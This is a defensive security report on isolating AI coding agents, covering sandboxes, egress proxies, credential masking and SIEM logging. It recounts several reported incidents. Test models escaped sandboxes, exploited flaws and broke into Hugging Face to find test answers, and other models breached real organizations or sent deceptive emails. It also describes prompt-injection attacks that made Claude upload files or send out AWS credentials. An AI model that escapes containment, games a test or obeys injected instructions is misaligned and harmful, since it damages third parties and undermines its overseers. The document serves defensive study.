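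Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. This looks like the larger concession. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. A company that hears "it runs in a virtual machine" could easily assume that the servers still run there too.

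Timing can also leave a gap. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have generally held up, while the parts it wrote itself have failed, including a proxy that filtered network traffic. That is a good argument for using existing isolation software instead of writing your own, though standard software has flaws too. Strong isolation also has a drawback for security teams, because EDR on the computer cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

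### Who uses a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed users before building SideKernel, an experimental microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. Of 80 people who answered an online questionnaire, 68 used AI coding agents. Among those 68:

- 26 (38.2%) were using an isolation environment for their agents
- 7 (10.3%) had used one and stopped
- 35 (51.5%) had never used one

Prasakis acknowledges that these are not reliable estimates for developers in general and expects real adoption to be much lower than 38%. The respondents came from Prasakis' professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech, where Prasakis was a student. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity.

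The survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Seven of the 35 "never" users said that the sandbox built into their agent was sufficient, so at least some of them presumably had one running. Counting all seven would raise the share to 33 of 68, or just under half. Twenty-six respondents, perhaps including some of those seven, used Codex, which applies its sandbox automatically, and they may not have thought of that as using one. The survey is better read as a measure of how many people deliberately set up isolation.

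Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Making sandboxes the default will reach people who have never considered one, whereas improving the software won't, because they aren't looking for it. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set up tools and logins again (8 people), getting network connections to work (8) and sharing files with the rest of the computer (7). Only 4 complained that the sandbox was slow, which fits the measurements of Firecracker. Startup delay seems to bother people less than the work of making a sandbox resemble their own computer.

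SideKernel is meant to remove that work. It connects the current folder automatically, carries over the user's Claude settings and lets the user paste images into the agent. Prasakis compared five microVM sandboxes on 23 features related to the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from the company behind Docker, each provided 19, while the other three provided 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests. The comparison also measured convenience, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

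### An unknown flaw at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. The tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Only some of these cases involved a failure of the isolation boundary.

The clearest of those was at OpenAI, where models were working in a sandbox with no direct internet access. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

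According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models began the intrusion on July 8 and compromised Hugging Face's systems on July 11–13. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and reached production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the incident on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the incident to its own models on July 20. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

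OpenAI had a warning on July 5, when it discovered that models under test had compromised the same supporting software through a different flaw. It took the software offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before the new intrusion began. Fixing a known flaw is necessary, but it gives little protection against a model that can find another.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It has also added two independent layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. The network restrictions are probably the more important change, because a virtual machine's stronger kernel boundary does little about a flaw in a service the sandbox is allowed to use. Companies that let agents install packages through an internal server rely on a similar service, and should count that server as part of the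 sandbox.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI described this case the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

### Tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The test machines had open internet access, so no boundary had failed. This access resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, and the models had been told they had none.

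In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another model published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The third model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

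In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of records that the first search had overlooked. It dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A much broader search of roughly 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure and suggested that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. That last point matters more to a security team because a company can't check what a model believes, but it can check whether a machine is connected to the internet.

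On August 4, OpenAI disclosed a similar case, also in a test run by Irregular. OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 actions against real people and organizations by models it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included deceptive emails and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

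These incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agent will attack somebody, because the models were instructed to attack and most had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The setup mistakes are much more ordinary. Several security executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* called them preventable. The executives sell security products or services, but they seem right about a test machine that nobody had checked.

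By the end of August, Anthropic had reached much the same view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and began using a classifier that ends a test if the model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access. While reviewing recent tests, it found more misconfigured sandboxes. Models had exploited the errors, but without compromising anything outside. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

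## Control of network access and credentials

Cutting agents off from the network completely would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but coding agents need it to install packages and support agents need it to look up orders. Companies therefore have to decide which addresses an agent may contact and which passwords and keys it can use there.

### Why file and network limits need each other

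A sandbox that restricts only file access is poor at preventing secrets from leaking. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read saved credentials by default, so only its network limits stop a hijacked command from sending them to an attacker.

A command can escape a sandbox that limits only the network by editing files that run outside it. For example, a command could edit .zshrc, a list of commands that a Mac runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and add a line that uploads the project. The next terminal window would run that line outside the sandbox, with an ordinary internet connection. Anthropic lets users turn off file isolation and keep the network rules, but warns about this kind of escape. Locking the list of permitted domains doesn't remove the risk, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

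### One connection from a sandboxed command

Suppose Claude Code runs curl, a common tool for fetching web addresses, to download a file from example.com. Its sandbox handles the connection as follows:

1. The command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, and on a Mac, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to Claude Code's proxy.
2. Curl finds the proxy's address in its settings and asks the proxy to connect to example.com. The proxy runs on the same computer, but outside the sandbox.
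3. The proxy compares the hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts out empty.
4. If the host is on the allowed list, the connection can go ahead, and if it is on the denied list, the proxy refuses it. If it is on neither, the command normally waits while Claude Code asks the user. Answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and a second option allows it in future sessions too.
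5. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address and refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses. One of these is 169.254.169.254, where programs on a cloud server can often obtain the server's own credentials.

Most database clients in this sandbox can't connect even to an allowed host because they ignore the proxy setting. Exempting them from the sandbox removes all their network limits.

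In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. Approval applies only to that command. Administrators can also enable a setting that refuses every host outside the company's list, regardless of what the user or the classifier would allow. Without this setting, when a developer runs Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can connect to any host that isn't explicitly denied.

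### OpenAI's network policy for Codex

Codex gives commands no network access by default. Network access and the filtering proxy have separate settings, and a user who turns on only network access gives commands an unrestricted connection. With both on, a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it.

OpenAI published these network rules from its own deployment in May 2026:

| Destination | Result |
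|---|---|
| login.microsoftonline.com | Allowed |
| Subdomains of openai.com | Allowed |
| Services on the same computer | Allowed |
| pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site | Denied |
| Unfamiliar domains | Approval required |

Codex's web search uses OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages. Unlisted sites need approval, and the rule against Pastebin prevents a tired user or a mistaken reviewing model from approving Pastebin.

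One way administrators can enforce such rules is to have Codex download them from OpenAI when an employee signs in, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. If the download fails and there is no valid saved copy, Codex continues without the rules. Administrators can also install the rules on the computer, which doesn't depend on a download. OpenAI uses both methods internally. Users can add their own domains unless an administrator makes the company's list exclusive, which the settings OpenAI published don't do.

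### What encryption hides from the proxy

Nearly all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. Curl sends the proxy the destination host and port, and everything after that passes through the proxy encrypted. The proxy therefore can't distinguish downloads from uploads or identify whose account a request uses.

Checking the hostname doesn't always reveal where a request will go. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host on the outside of the encrypted connection and a different host inside it. If one hosting network serves both, the request may reach the second host. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could get past the domain list this way. In DNS rebinding, a domain resolves to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to a private one when the connection is made. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate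 it, because eliminating it would require connecting to the exact address that Codex had checked.

A proxy can inspect more of the traffic if it decrypts it. The proxy presents its own certificate to the command, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The company can then set rules for uploads, accounts and content. Even a rule that permits only downloads requires decryption. In its download-only mode, *zerobox-network-proxy*, a package that republishes Codex's proxy, blocks encrypted connections unless it can decrypt them.

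Decryption has costs:

- Programs that accept only one particular certificate, a practice called pinning, stop working.
- On Macs, tools such as GitHub's command-line program can fail their certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox. For companies with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic's remedy is a setting named "enableWeakerNetworkIsolation".
- The proxy handles passwords and documents in readable form, so it becomes a target in the same way as a prompt gateway.

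Claude Code doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting does, but only to insert credentials, not to filter content. A company that wants to filter content has to supply its own proxy, and Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts then no longer apply to traffic sent to that proxy.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

Claude Cowork needs to reach api.anthropic.com, so Anthropic put that address on its list of permitted domains. The same address accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. In an attack that Anthropic described in May 2026, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the files through because the hostname was permitted.

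Anthropic credits the discovery to an outside party it does not name. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the attack two days after Cowork's release and attributed it to "known-but-unresolved" isolation flaws. Willison (2026) relayed the finding on January 14 in a post with the same title. This makes the problem look less surprising than Anthropic's account suggests, which lists it among the risks the company missed.

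Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that decrypts traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works there. Anthropic also now treats allowing a domain as giving the agent every function available at that domain.

On that view, the most useful domains are often the riskiest. Codex's cloud version offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains for installing software, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. An attacker can open an account on GitHub as easily as on Pastebin, and Anthropic warns that allowing github.com can give attackers a way to send stolen data out. A company can reduce the risk by running its own copy of the packages its developers need and allowing only that server, although OpenAI's models escaped through such a server in July.

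OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also describes a setting companies can use to restrict cloud agents to request types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. It illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks Codex to run a script that posts the project's latest change to an outside testing site. Either the ready-made domain list or the read-only setting would stop that script. However, the read-only setting still allows data to leave in a web address, where an attacker could read it if they can see requests to a permitted site.

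### The phished employee

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could get an employee to give Claude Code a malicious prompt. The researcher emailed an employee asking for help and included a prompt ready to paste, and the employee launched Claude Code with it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

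The result comes from one prompt tested on one setup, and doesn't show how often employees fall for such emails. A detector has little to find here, as with the insider's request to clean up the firewall logs. Anthropic notes that a human contractor who received the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic groups this exercise with the Cowork attack as cases in which data left "through a permitted path", but the two are less alike than that suggests. The Cowork attack used a domain that the product needed, while Anthropic's account of the exercise doesn't identify the outside address or mention any rule that allowed it. Anthropic's remedy is to block the connection and keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach, which existing sandboxes can do.

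Claude Code's default network rules might not have been enough. They would have blocked the connection until the employee approved it, and the employee, who had just agreed to run the prompt, might well have done so. An allowlist that only administrators can extend is safer here.

The attack also spread unintentionally when staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, which some of Anthropic's internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, the company added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

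### How credential masking works

The AWS credentials were worth stealing because anyone who has them can use them from anywhere. According to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the underlying problem is that an agent can both use a credential and reveal it.

The simplest way to protect a credential is to withhold it from the agent. Claude Code can block sandboxed commands from reading chosen files and remove chosen environment variables, but it has no built-in list, so someone has to name each file and variable. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's software and removes them before the agent starts. Neither approach helps if the agent itself has to log in to a service.

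Credential masking lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. With a GitHub token in Claude Code, it works like this:

1. An administrator marks the token as masked and names api.github.com as the only host that may receive it.
2. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session. Sandboxed commands find the placeholder where the token would normally be.
3. The agent runs a command that lists pull requests, and the command sends the placeholder to GitHub as if it were the token.
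4. The proxy confirms that the host is on the list of permitted domains, decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
5. Because the request is going to api.github.com, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

If injected text makes the agent send its token to another host, the attacker gets only a useless placeholder. If the proxy's decryption is off, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, without exposing the real token. AWS requests contain a signature calculated from the secret, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads.

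Small configuration mistakes can weaken credential masking. If the configuration doesn't specify a host for a masked token, the proxy usually inserts the real token in requests to every permitted domain. When Claude Code masks part of a file, it uses a pattern to find the secret, and if nothing matches, commands can read the real file by default. On Macs, Claude Code blocks access to masked files instead of substituting a placeholder, so programs that log in with those files stop working.

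Keeping secrets in a vault is not enough. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that the agent's code can still read a secret once a company moves it from secure storage into the agent's environment.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that their company, Corvic, sells. They ran code in its sandbox and looked for a GitHub credential in environment variables, common file locations and requests to other sites. All 16 checks had the expected result. The code could log in to GitHub, and the credential didn't appear in any of the places they searched. A connection to a different service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The test was small and run by the vendor, and it didn't cover several likely attacks, such as redirects from a permitted site to another one.

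### What masking doesn't prevent

Masking protects the credential, but the agent can still misuse the service. An agent with a masked GitHub token can publish private code or delete a repository if the token permits it. Masking the token would not have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's database if the cloud platform was a permitted host.

Kenney and colleagues make the same distinction in their risk scores. The vault lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. With masking, someone who hijacks an agent can use its key only through the proxy and only while the agent is running, whereas someone who steals an unmasked key can use it from another computer for months.

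Keeping credentials outside the agent gives the company a place to apply further limits. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare design in which a separate container holds each agent's credentials and restricts the number, size and destination of that agent's requests. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway inserts a secret only after a policy check has authorized the specific call.

### Tracekit Box

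Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, combines most of these controls in one open-source system, released in October 2026. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card, so its connections can leave only through a proxy on the host. For a domain on the permitted list, the proxy does the following:

1. It looks up the address and refuses private addresses and those that hand out cloud credentials.
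2. It asks a separate program called the signer, which the agent can't reach, to approve the connection and add a signed record of the decision.
3. It connects to the address it has already checked, which prevents DNS rebinding.
4. It confirms that the server name at the start of the encrypted connection matches the requested host.

If a domain isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and then a person has two minutes to approve the connection. The proxy looks up the address only after that, because the lookup sends the domain name to servers that an attacker may control, and an agent could hide data in the name. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report of an agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through such lookups, which the network filter didn't cover.

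Secrets stay on the host, and the agent gets only placeholders. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real secret only in requests to exact hostnames, and only in one header, the part of a request where login details normally go. If the proxy replaced placeholders anywhere in a request, an agent could put one in a comment on a permitted site, and the proxy might publish the real secret there. The proxy also removes the secret from replies. Tracekit Box never copies .env files into the virtual machine, so the agent in the .env example would have no passwords to send.

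By default, the proxy decrypts only connections to hosts that receive a secret. Ghosh presents the server-name check as a defense against domain fronting, but the proxy can't check whether the request inside an encrypted connection names a different host. It can decrypt all connections instead, but clients that pin certificates will then reject the proxy's certificate.

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on October 26. In one, the proxy held a connection to an unlisted site, and the connection failed when nobody approved it. In another, the proxy inserted a secret for the right host, and in a third it blocked the placeholder when a command put it in a different header. Each check is a scripted test of a single case. Ghosh hasn't yet asked a capable agent to try to escape, and reports no measurements of how much the system slows an agent down.

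Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to find bugs. It found nine bugs, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the record showed the right one. Ghosh fixed all nine. The result fits Anthropic's experience that the newly written parts of a sandbox are the most likely to fail.

Tracekit Box controls which hosts an agent can contact, but not what it sends them. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads packages for the Go programming language from whatever address is in the request. If a company permits that service, an agent can use it to pass data to an attacker's domain.

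### What the restrictions cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 programming and system tasks, three times each. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only listed domains, could write only to a few folders and could not use administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under this policy.

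The researchers also tested the loss of administrator rights alone. They give full figures for two agents, with the cost of one run through all 89 tasks:

| Agent | No restrictions | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9%, $13.28 | 56.6%, $14.25 | 53.9%, $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0%, $46.20 | 73.0%, $81.59 | 74.9%, $123.49 |

Most of the drop in these two agents' success rates came from losing administrator rights. Adding the network and file limits changed the rates by less than three percentage points, a small difference for a test with three attempts per task, but raised Grok 4.5's costs by about half. The effects of the network and file limits can't be separated in this study. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions, so they encountered them only as errors. Claude Code reports the blocked host to the model,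 which might prevent some wasted attempts.

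## What gateways and sandboxes report to the SIEM

When a proxy refuses an agent's connection, the model gets an error and the developer may see a message, but the security team finds out only if a record reaches the SIEM. The same is true of every verdict from a gateway, a hook or a policy engine. These records can show why the process in the .env example read a file and opened a connection, where EDR shows an analyst only that it did.

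### From event to searchable record

Codex can send its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records programs produce and supplies software to move them. Suppose Codex's proxy refuses a connection to Pastebin. The record of that refusal reaches an analyst in four steps:

1. Codex emits an event, a small record of what happened and when.
2. An exporter sends the event to a collector, a program that receives and forwards records. In the settings that OpenAI published, the exporter sends it to an address on the same computer.
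3. The collector or the SIEM converts the event to shared fields. If one product records the host as "dest" and another as "server", both end up under one name. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) has the collector remove sensitive content too, before it exports anything.
4. The SIEM stores the result in a table that analysts can search.

Information can be lost at any step. If the agent software has no event for an action, later steps can't add one. A converter that doesn't recognize a field may drop it or put it in a catch-all column that few searches cover.

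Codex can log user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of MCP servers, and connections that its proxy allowed or denied. A separate setting determines whether the log includes the text of the prompts, and OpenAI's published settings turn it on. When endpoint software reports that Codex did something suspicious, OpenAI uses these logs to interpret the alert by checking the original request and the approvals.

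Other agents are starting to offer telemetry export. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of OpenTelemetry export for its developer platform, which includes agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The export consists of traces. A trace records one request as a set of timed steps, called spans, that share a trace ID.

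### The fields an investigator needs

| Field | What an investigator can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| User | Who asked. An insider's request to delete logs looks like the agent's own idea. |
| Agent identity | Whether the developer or the agent acted, and which agent to disable |
| Session or trace ID | Which prompt led to which command |
| Model | Which other agents use a model that fell for the same text |
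| Tool and arguments | What the agent did. "Shell" covers both listing a folder and posting a password file. |
| Policy version | Whether a rule failed or didn't exist yet |
| Verdict | Whether the action went ahead |
| Destination | Where the data went, and which other computers contacted the same address |

A verdict needs to include both what the detector concluded and what the control then did. If a record contains only the word "malicious", an analyst can't tell whether the control stopped a theft in block mode or allowed it in audit mode.

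A session can include many requests, each with its own trace, so an analyst who searches by trace ID alone can miss a malicious page that the agent read two requests earlier. Searching by session ID may miss it too. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or project files loads again every time the agent starts, so the harmful command may come in a later session than the page that caused it.

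### Splunk's add-on for LiteLLM and Bifrost

The LiteLLM and Bifrost gateways record similar information in different formats. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* describes an add-on for the SIEM Splunk that lets analysts search both gateways' records at once. The add-on gives each gateway's records their own "sourcetype", Splunk's label for a data format, and then converts both to shared fields for the model, provider, token usage, cost, latency, tool calls, retries and failures. Analysts can also read the prompts and replies.

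The add-on also flags errors, retries, requests with unusually many tokens, and activity outside working hours. These flags help detect unexpectedly high spending or a stolen key. They would probably miss the .env theft, because the agent makes a few short, successful requests while the developer is at work.

Soto thinks a SOC needs more than performance data, and asks for logs that include the user or agent, the service account, the policy and its version, the verdict, and any approval or exception, a list close to the table above. But Soto's list of the add-on's shared fields omits both the user and the policy version, although one dashboard breaks events down by verdict. A company should check which of these fields its own gateway records before relying on them.

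Soto promises "end-to-end visibility" only for a properly instrumented system, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that an agent's planning, local tools and any calls that bypass the gateway need separate instrumentation. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, so this concession goes against the company's interest.

### Agent tables in Microsoft Sentinel

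Sentinel is Microsoft's SIEM. It shares a portal with Defender, and an analyst investigating an agent may need tables from both:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| ASimAgentEventLogs | Events from different agent products, in shared columns |
| CopilotActivity | Audit records from Microsoft's Copilot products |
| CloudAppEvents | Activity in Copilot and other AI apps |
| BehaviorInfo | Detections by Agent 365's real-time protection |
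| AgentsInfo | An inventory of agents and their settings |

The first and most ambitious lets an analyst search every agent product through a single query function, without learning each product's format. But the schema is at version 0.1.0, and Microsoft requires only basic fields such as the time, product and vendor. The user, session, model and tool are optional. Microsoft hasn't standardized event types either, because agents can do too many different things.

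Microsoft's list of columns includes one for the tool's name but none specifically for its arguments, the verdict, the policy version or the network destination. In the .env example, a record could show that the agent used the shell but not the command. A product can put the command in a general-purpose column, but then analysts have to know how each product records it, which the shared table was supposed to make unnecessary.

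CopilotActivity is better for watching administrators than for watching agents. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) lists 22 record types, 16 of which concern changes to plugins, workspaces, prompt collections and settings. According to Microsoft, CloudAppEvents can supply the user, the agent's name, the prompt content and matches with the company's sensitivity labels.

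On July 1, 2026, Microsoft began requiring an Agent 365 license for its Copilot Studio and Foundry agent security features. It also replaced alerts from Agent 365's existing real-time protection rules with records in the BehaviorInfo table, so teams that relied on those alerts had to query that table instead. Existing rules set to block stopped blocking that day, and an administrator had to recreate them to restore blocking. The name of the inventory table also needs checking, because Microsoft's notice about the change calls it AgentInfo, while its inventory instructions call it AgentsInfo.

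### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary

OpenTelemetry makes it easy to move records between products, but two products can both use it correctly and still name the same thing differently. Its conventions for generative AI are meant to fix this by defining names for the model, the token counts, the steps an agent takes and the calls it makes over MCP.

The names keep changing. According to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", and version 1.39 added MCP. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang found that they were still marked "Development" on August 21 and had no official release there.

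A company can easily end up with several versions of the naming conventions at once. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises software that uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. One agent may therefore send "gen_ai.system" while another sends "gen_ai.provider.name". A search for the second name misses the first agent's records without producing an error. Fngi (2026) describes this danger for dashboards in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, and suggests converting the names before the records reach the SIEM and regularly checking that nothing is missing.

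Somebody also has to add the conventions to each agent framework and maintain them as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) calls this substantial engineering work and reports on tests in which a team of AI agents did much of it and engineers reviewed the result.

Developers designed much of this vocabulary for finding bugs and tracking costs. Wang's overview mentions quality scores but no field for a policy version or an allow-or-deny decision, so a security team will probably have to add those fields.

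### OCSF and the word "agent"

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines shared fields for security events such as sign-ins, network connections and process starts. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added optional fields for AI, including the model, the tokens used and the role of each message. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, backed OCSF in December 2025, with ratification as an international standard planned by June 2026. OCSF's maintainers have also started working with OpenTelemetry's.

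The security nonprofit OWASP proposes recording an agent's tool call in OCSF under an existing event class, API Activity (6003). The MCP server goes in the service field, "tools/call" in the operation field, and the agent in the user field. Companies could then find agents with their existing searches for API activity. But with the agent in the user field, the company needs another field for the person who gave the agent its task, or it will lose the first item in the table of fields.

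In OCSF, an "agent" is a security sensor such as EDR software, according to a copy of the definitions in lmodel's *Class*. An analyst who searches the agent field for a hijacked AI agent will find security sensors instead.

### One theft in four sets of records

The following invented log shows the .env theft at a company that runs its prompt gateway in audit mode and has an egress proxy. The agent software gives the developer's request the trace ID 7f3a.

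| Time | Source | Event | Result | IDs in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Gateway | Prompt with a question about the documentation | Allowed, policy 12 | Trace 7f3a |
| 10:14:04 | Agent | Tool call: fetch docs.example.org | Completed | Trace 7f3a |
| 10:14:06 | Gateway | Prompt that now includes the page | Flagged but allowed, policy 12 | Trace 7f3a |
| 10:14:09 | Agent | Tool call: shell command to post .env to drop.example.net | Started | Trace 7f3a, laptop 88, process 4412 |
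| 10:14:09 | EDR | Process read .env | Recorded | Laptop 88, process 4412 |
| 10:14:10 | Proxy | Connection to drop.example.net | Denied | Trace 7f3a |

An analyst who starts from the denied connection can search for trace 7f3a and get five of the six rows. The EDR record doesn't include the trace ID, so the analyst has to find that record by the laptop and process number in the second tool call. That search needs a narrow time range because computers reuse process numbers. If the process runs in a container, its number there can differ from the one EDR records outside, and the records won't match unless something maps one number to the other.

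The joined records show more than any single source could: the developer asked only about documentation, the suspicious page arrived three seconds before the command, and the proxy stopped the command from reaching the attacker. Without the trace ID, the analyst would have to match records by laptop and time, which is unreliable if the developer has three agents running.

The join works only if the agent software passes the ID along. The W3C Trace Context standard puts the ID in a header on each web request, and OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions use the same method. A proxy built into the agent software, like Codex's, can get the ID directly, but a separate proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't read a header inside the encrypted connection. One solution is to give each session its own login to the proxy.

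### Mapping events to MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. Splunk's add-on is meant to support rules that detect these techniques, and Soto names LLM Prompt Injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, collection, exfiltration, and the poisoning of context or tool data.

In the invented log, a rule could label the flagged prompt as LLM Prompt Injection, the shell command as AI Agent Tool Invocation and the denied connection as attempted exfiltration. The rule has to consider the arguments, the destination or earlier events as well as the event type, because the harmless request for the documentation page is also a tool call. A label is therefore an interpretation, and analysts should keep the original record so they can check the label against it.

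The labels give analysts at different companies the same name for the same attack, and let a SOC list the techniques it has no rule for. They don't show how well a rule works. A product "aligned with ATLAS" may have a prompt injection rule that misses most injections.

### What EDR cannot see

Claude Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single opaque process to EDR on the same computer. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, because security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR couldn't look inside. So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. An eight-second theft, like the one in the invented log, would be over before anyone retrieved the event logs.

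A company that runs its own virtual machines can install a sensor in each one, though this adds some startup time and uses some memory. It can also monitor the machines from outside with a proxy, which records every connection that goes through it.

Neither option is available for agents on a supplier's servers. Microsoft's *Agent observability in Azure Monitor at Ignite 2026* (2026) states that customers can't instrument a managed platform's internal code and that they depend on the records its provider chooses to expose. For these agents, the export format and the list of events should be part of the purchasing decision.

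Vendors sometimes describe the blind spot as larger than it is. In an interview, *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), the security company's chief product officer said that conventional EDR can't see inside agent platforms. He described Claude on a user's device as a virtual machine with the language model embedded in it, but the model runs on a server, and Claude Code runs as ordinary processes that EDR can monitor. Corde is right that a gateway at the network's edge misses what an agent does to local files. SentinelOne's new product connects the prompt with the activity that follows on the computer, much as the invented log does.

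### Passwords and personal data in stored prompts

The gateway's most useful record in the invented log is the flagged prompt, because it contains the attacker's sentence. The next prompt might also contain the developer's passwords. If the gateway stores that prompt in full, anyone who can search the SIEM can read the passwords.

Agents make this worse by sending the whole conversation on every pass. If the passwords enter the conversation on the third of 100 passes, logging every prompt in full stores them 98 times. If each pass adds the same amount of text, the log also holds 5,050 units of text (1 + 2 + … + 100) instead of 100. Storing only the new messages avoids both problems, as long as the software can reconstruct the conversation.

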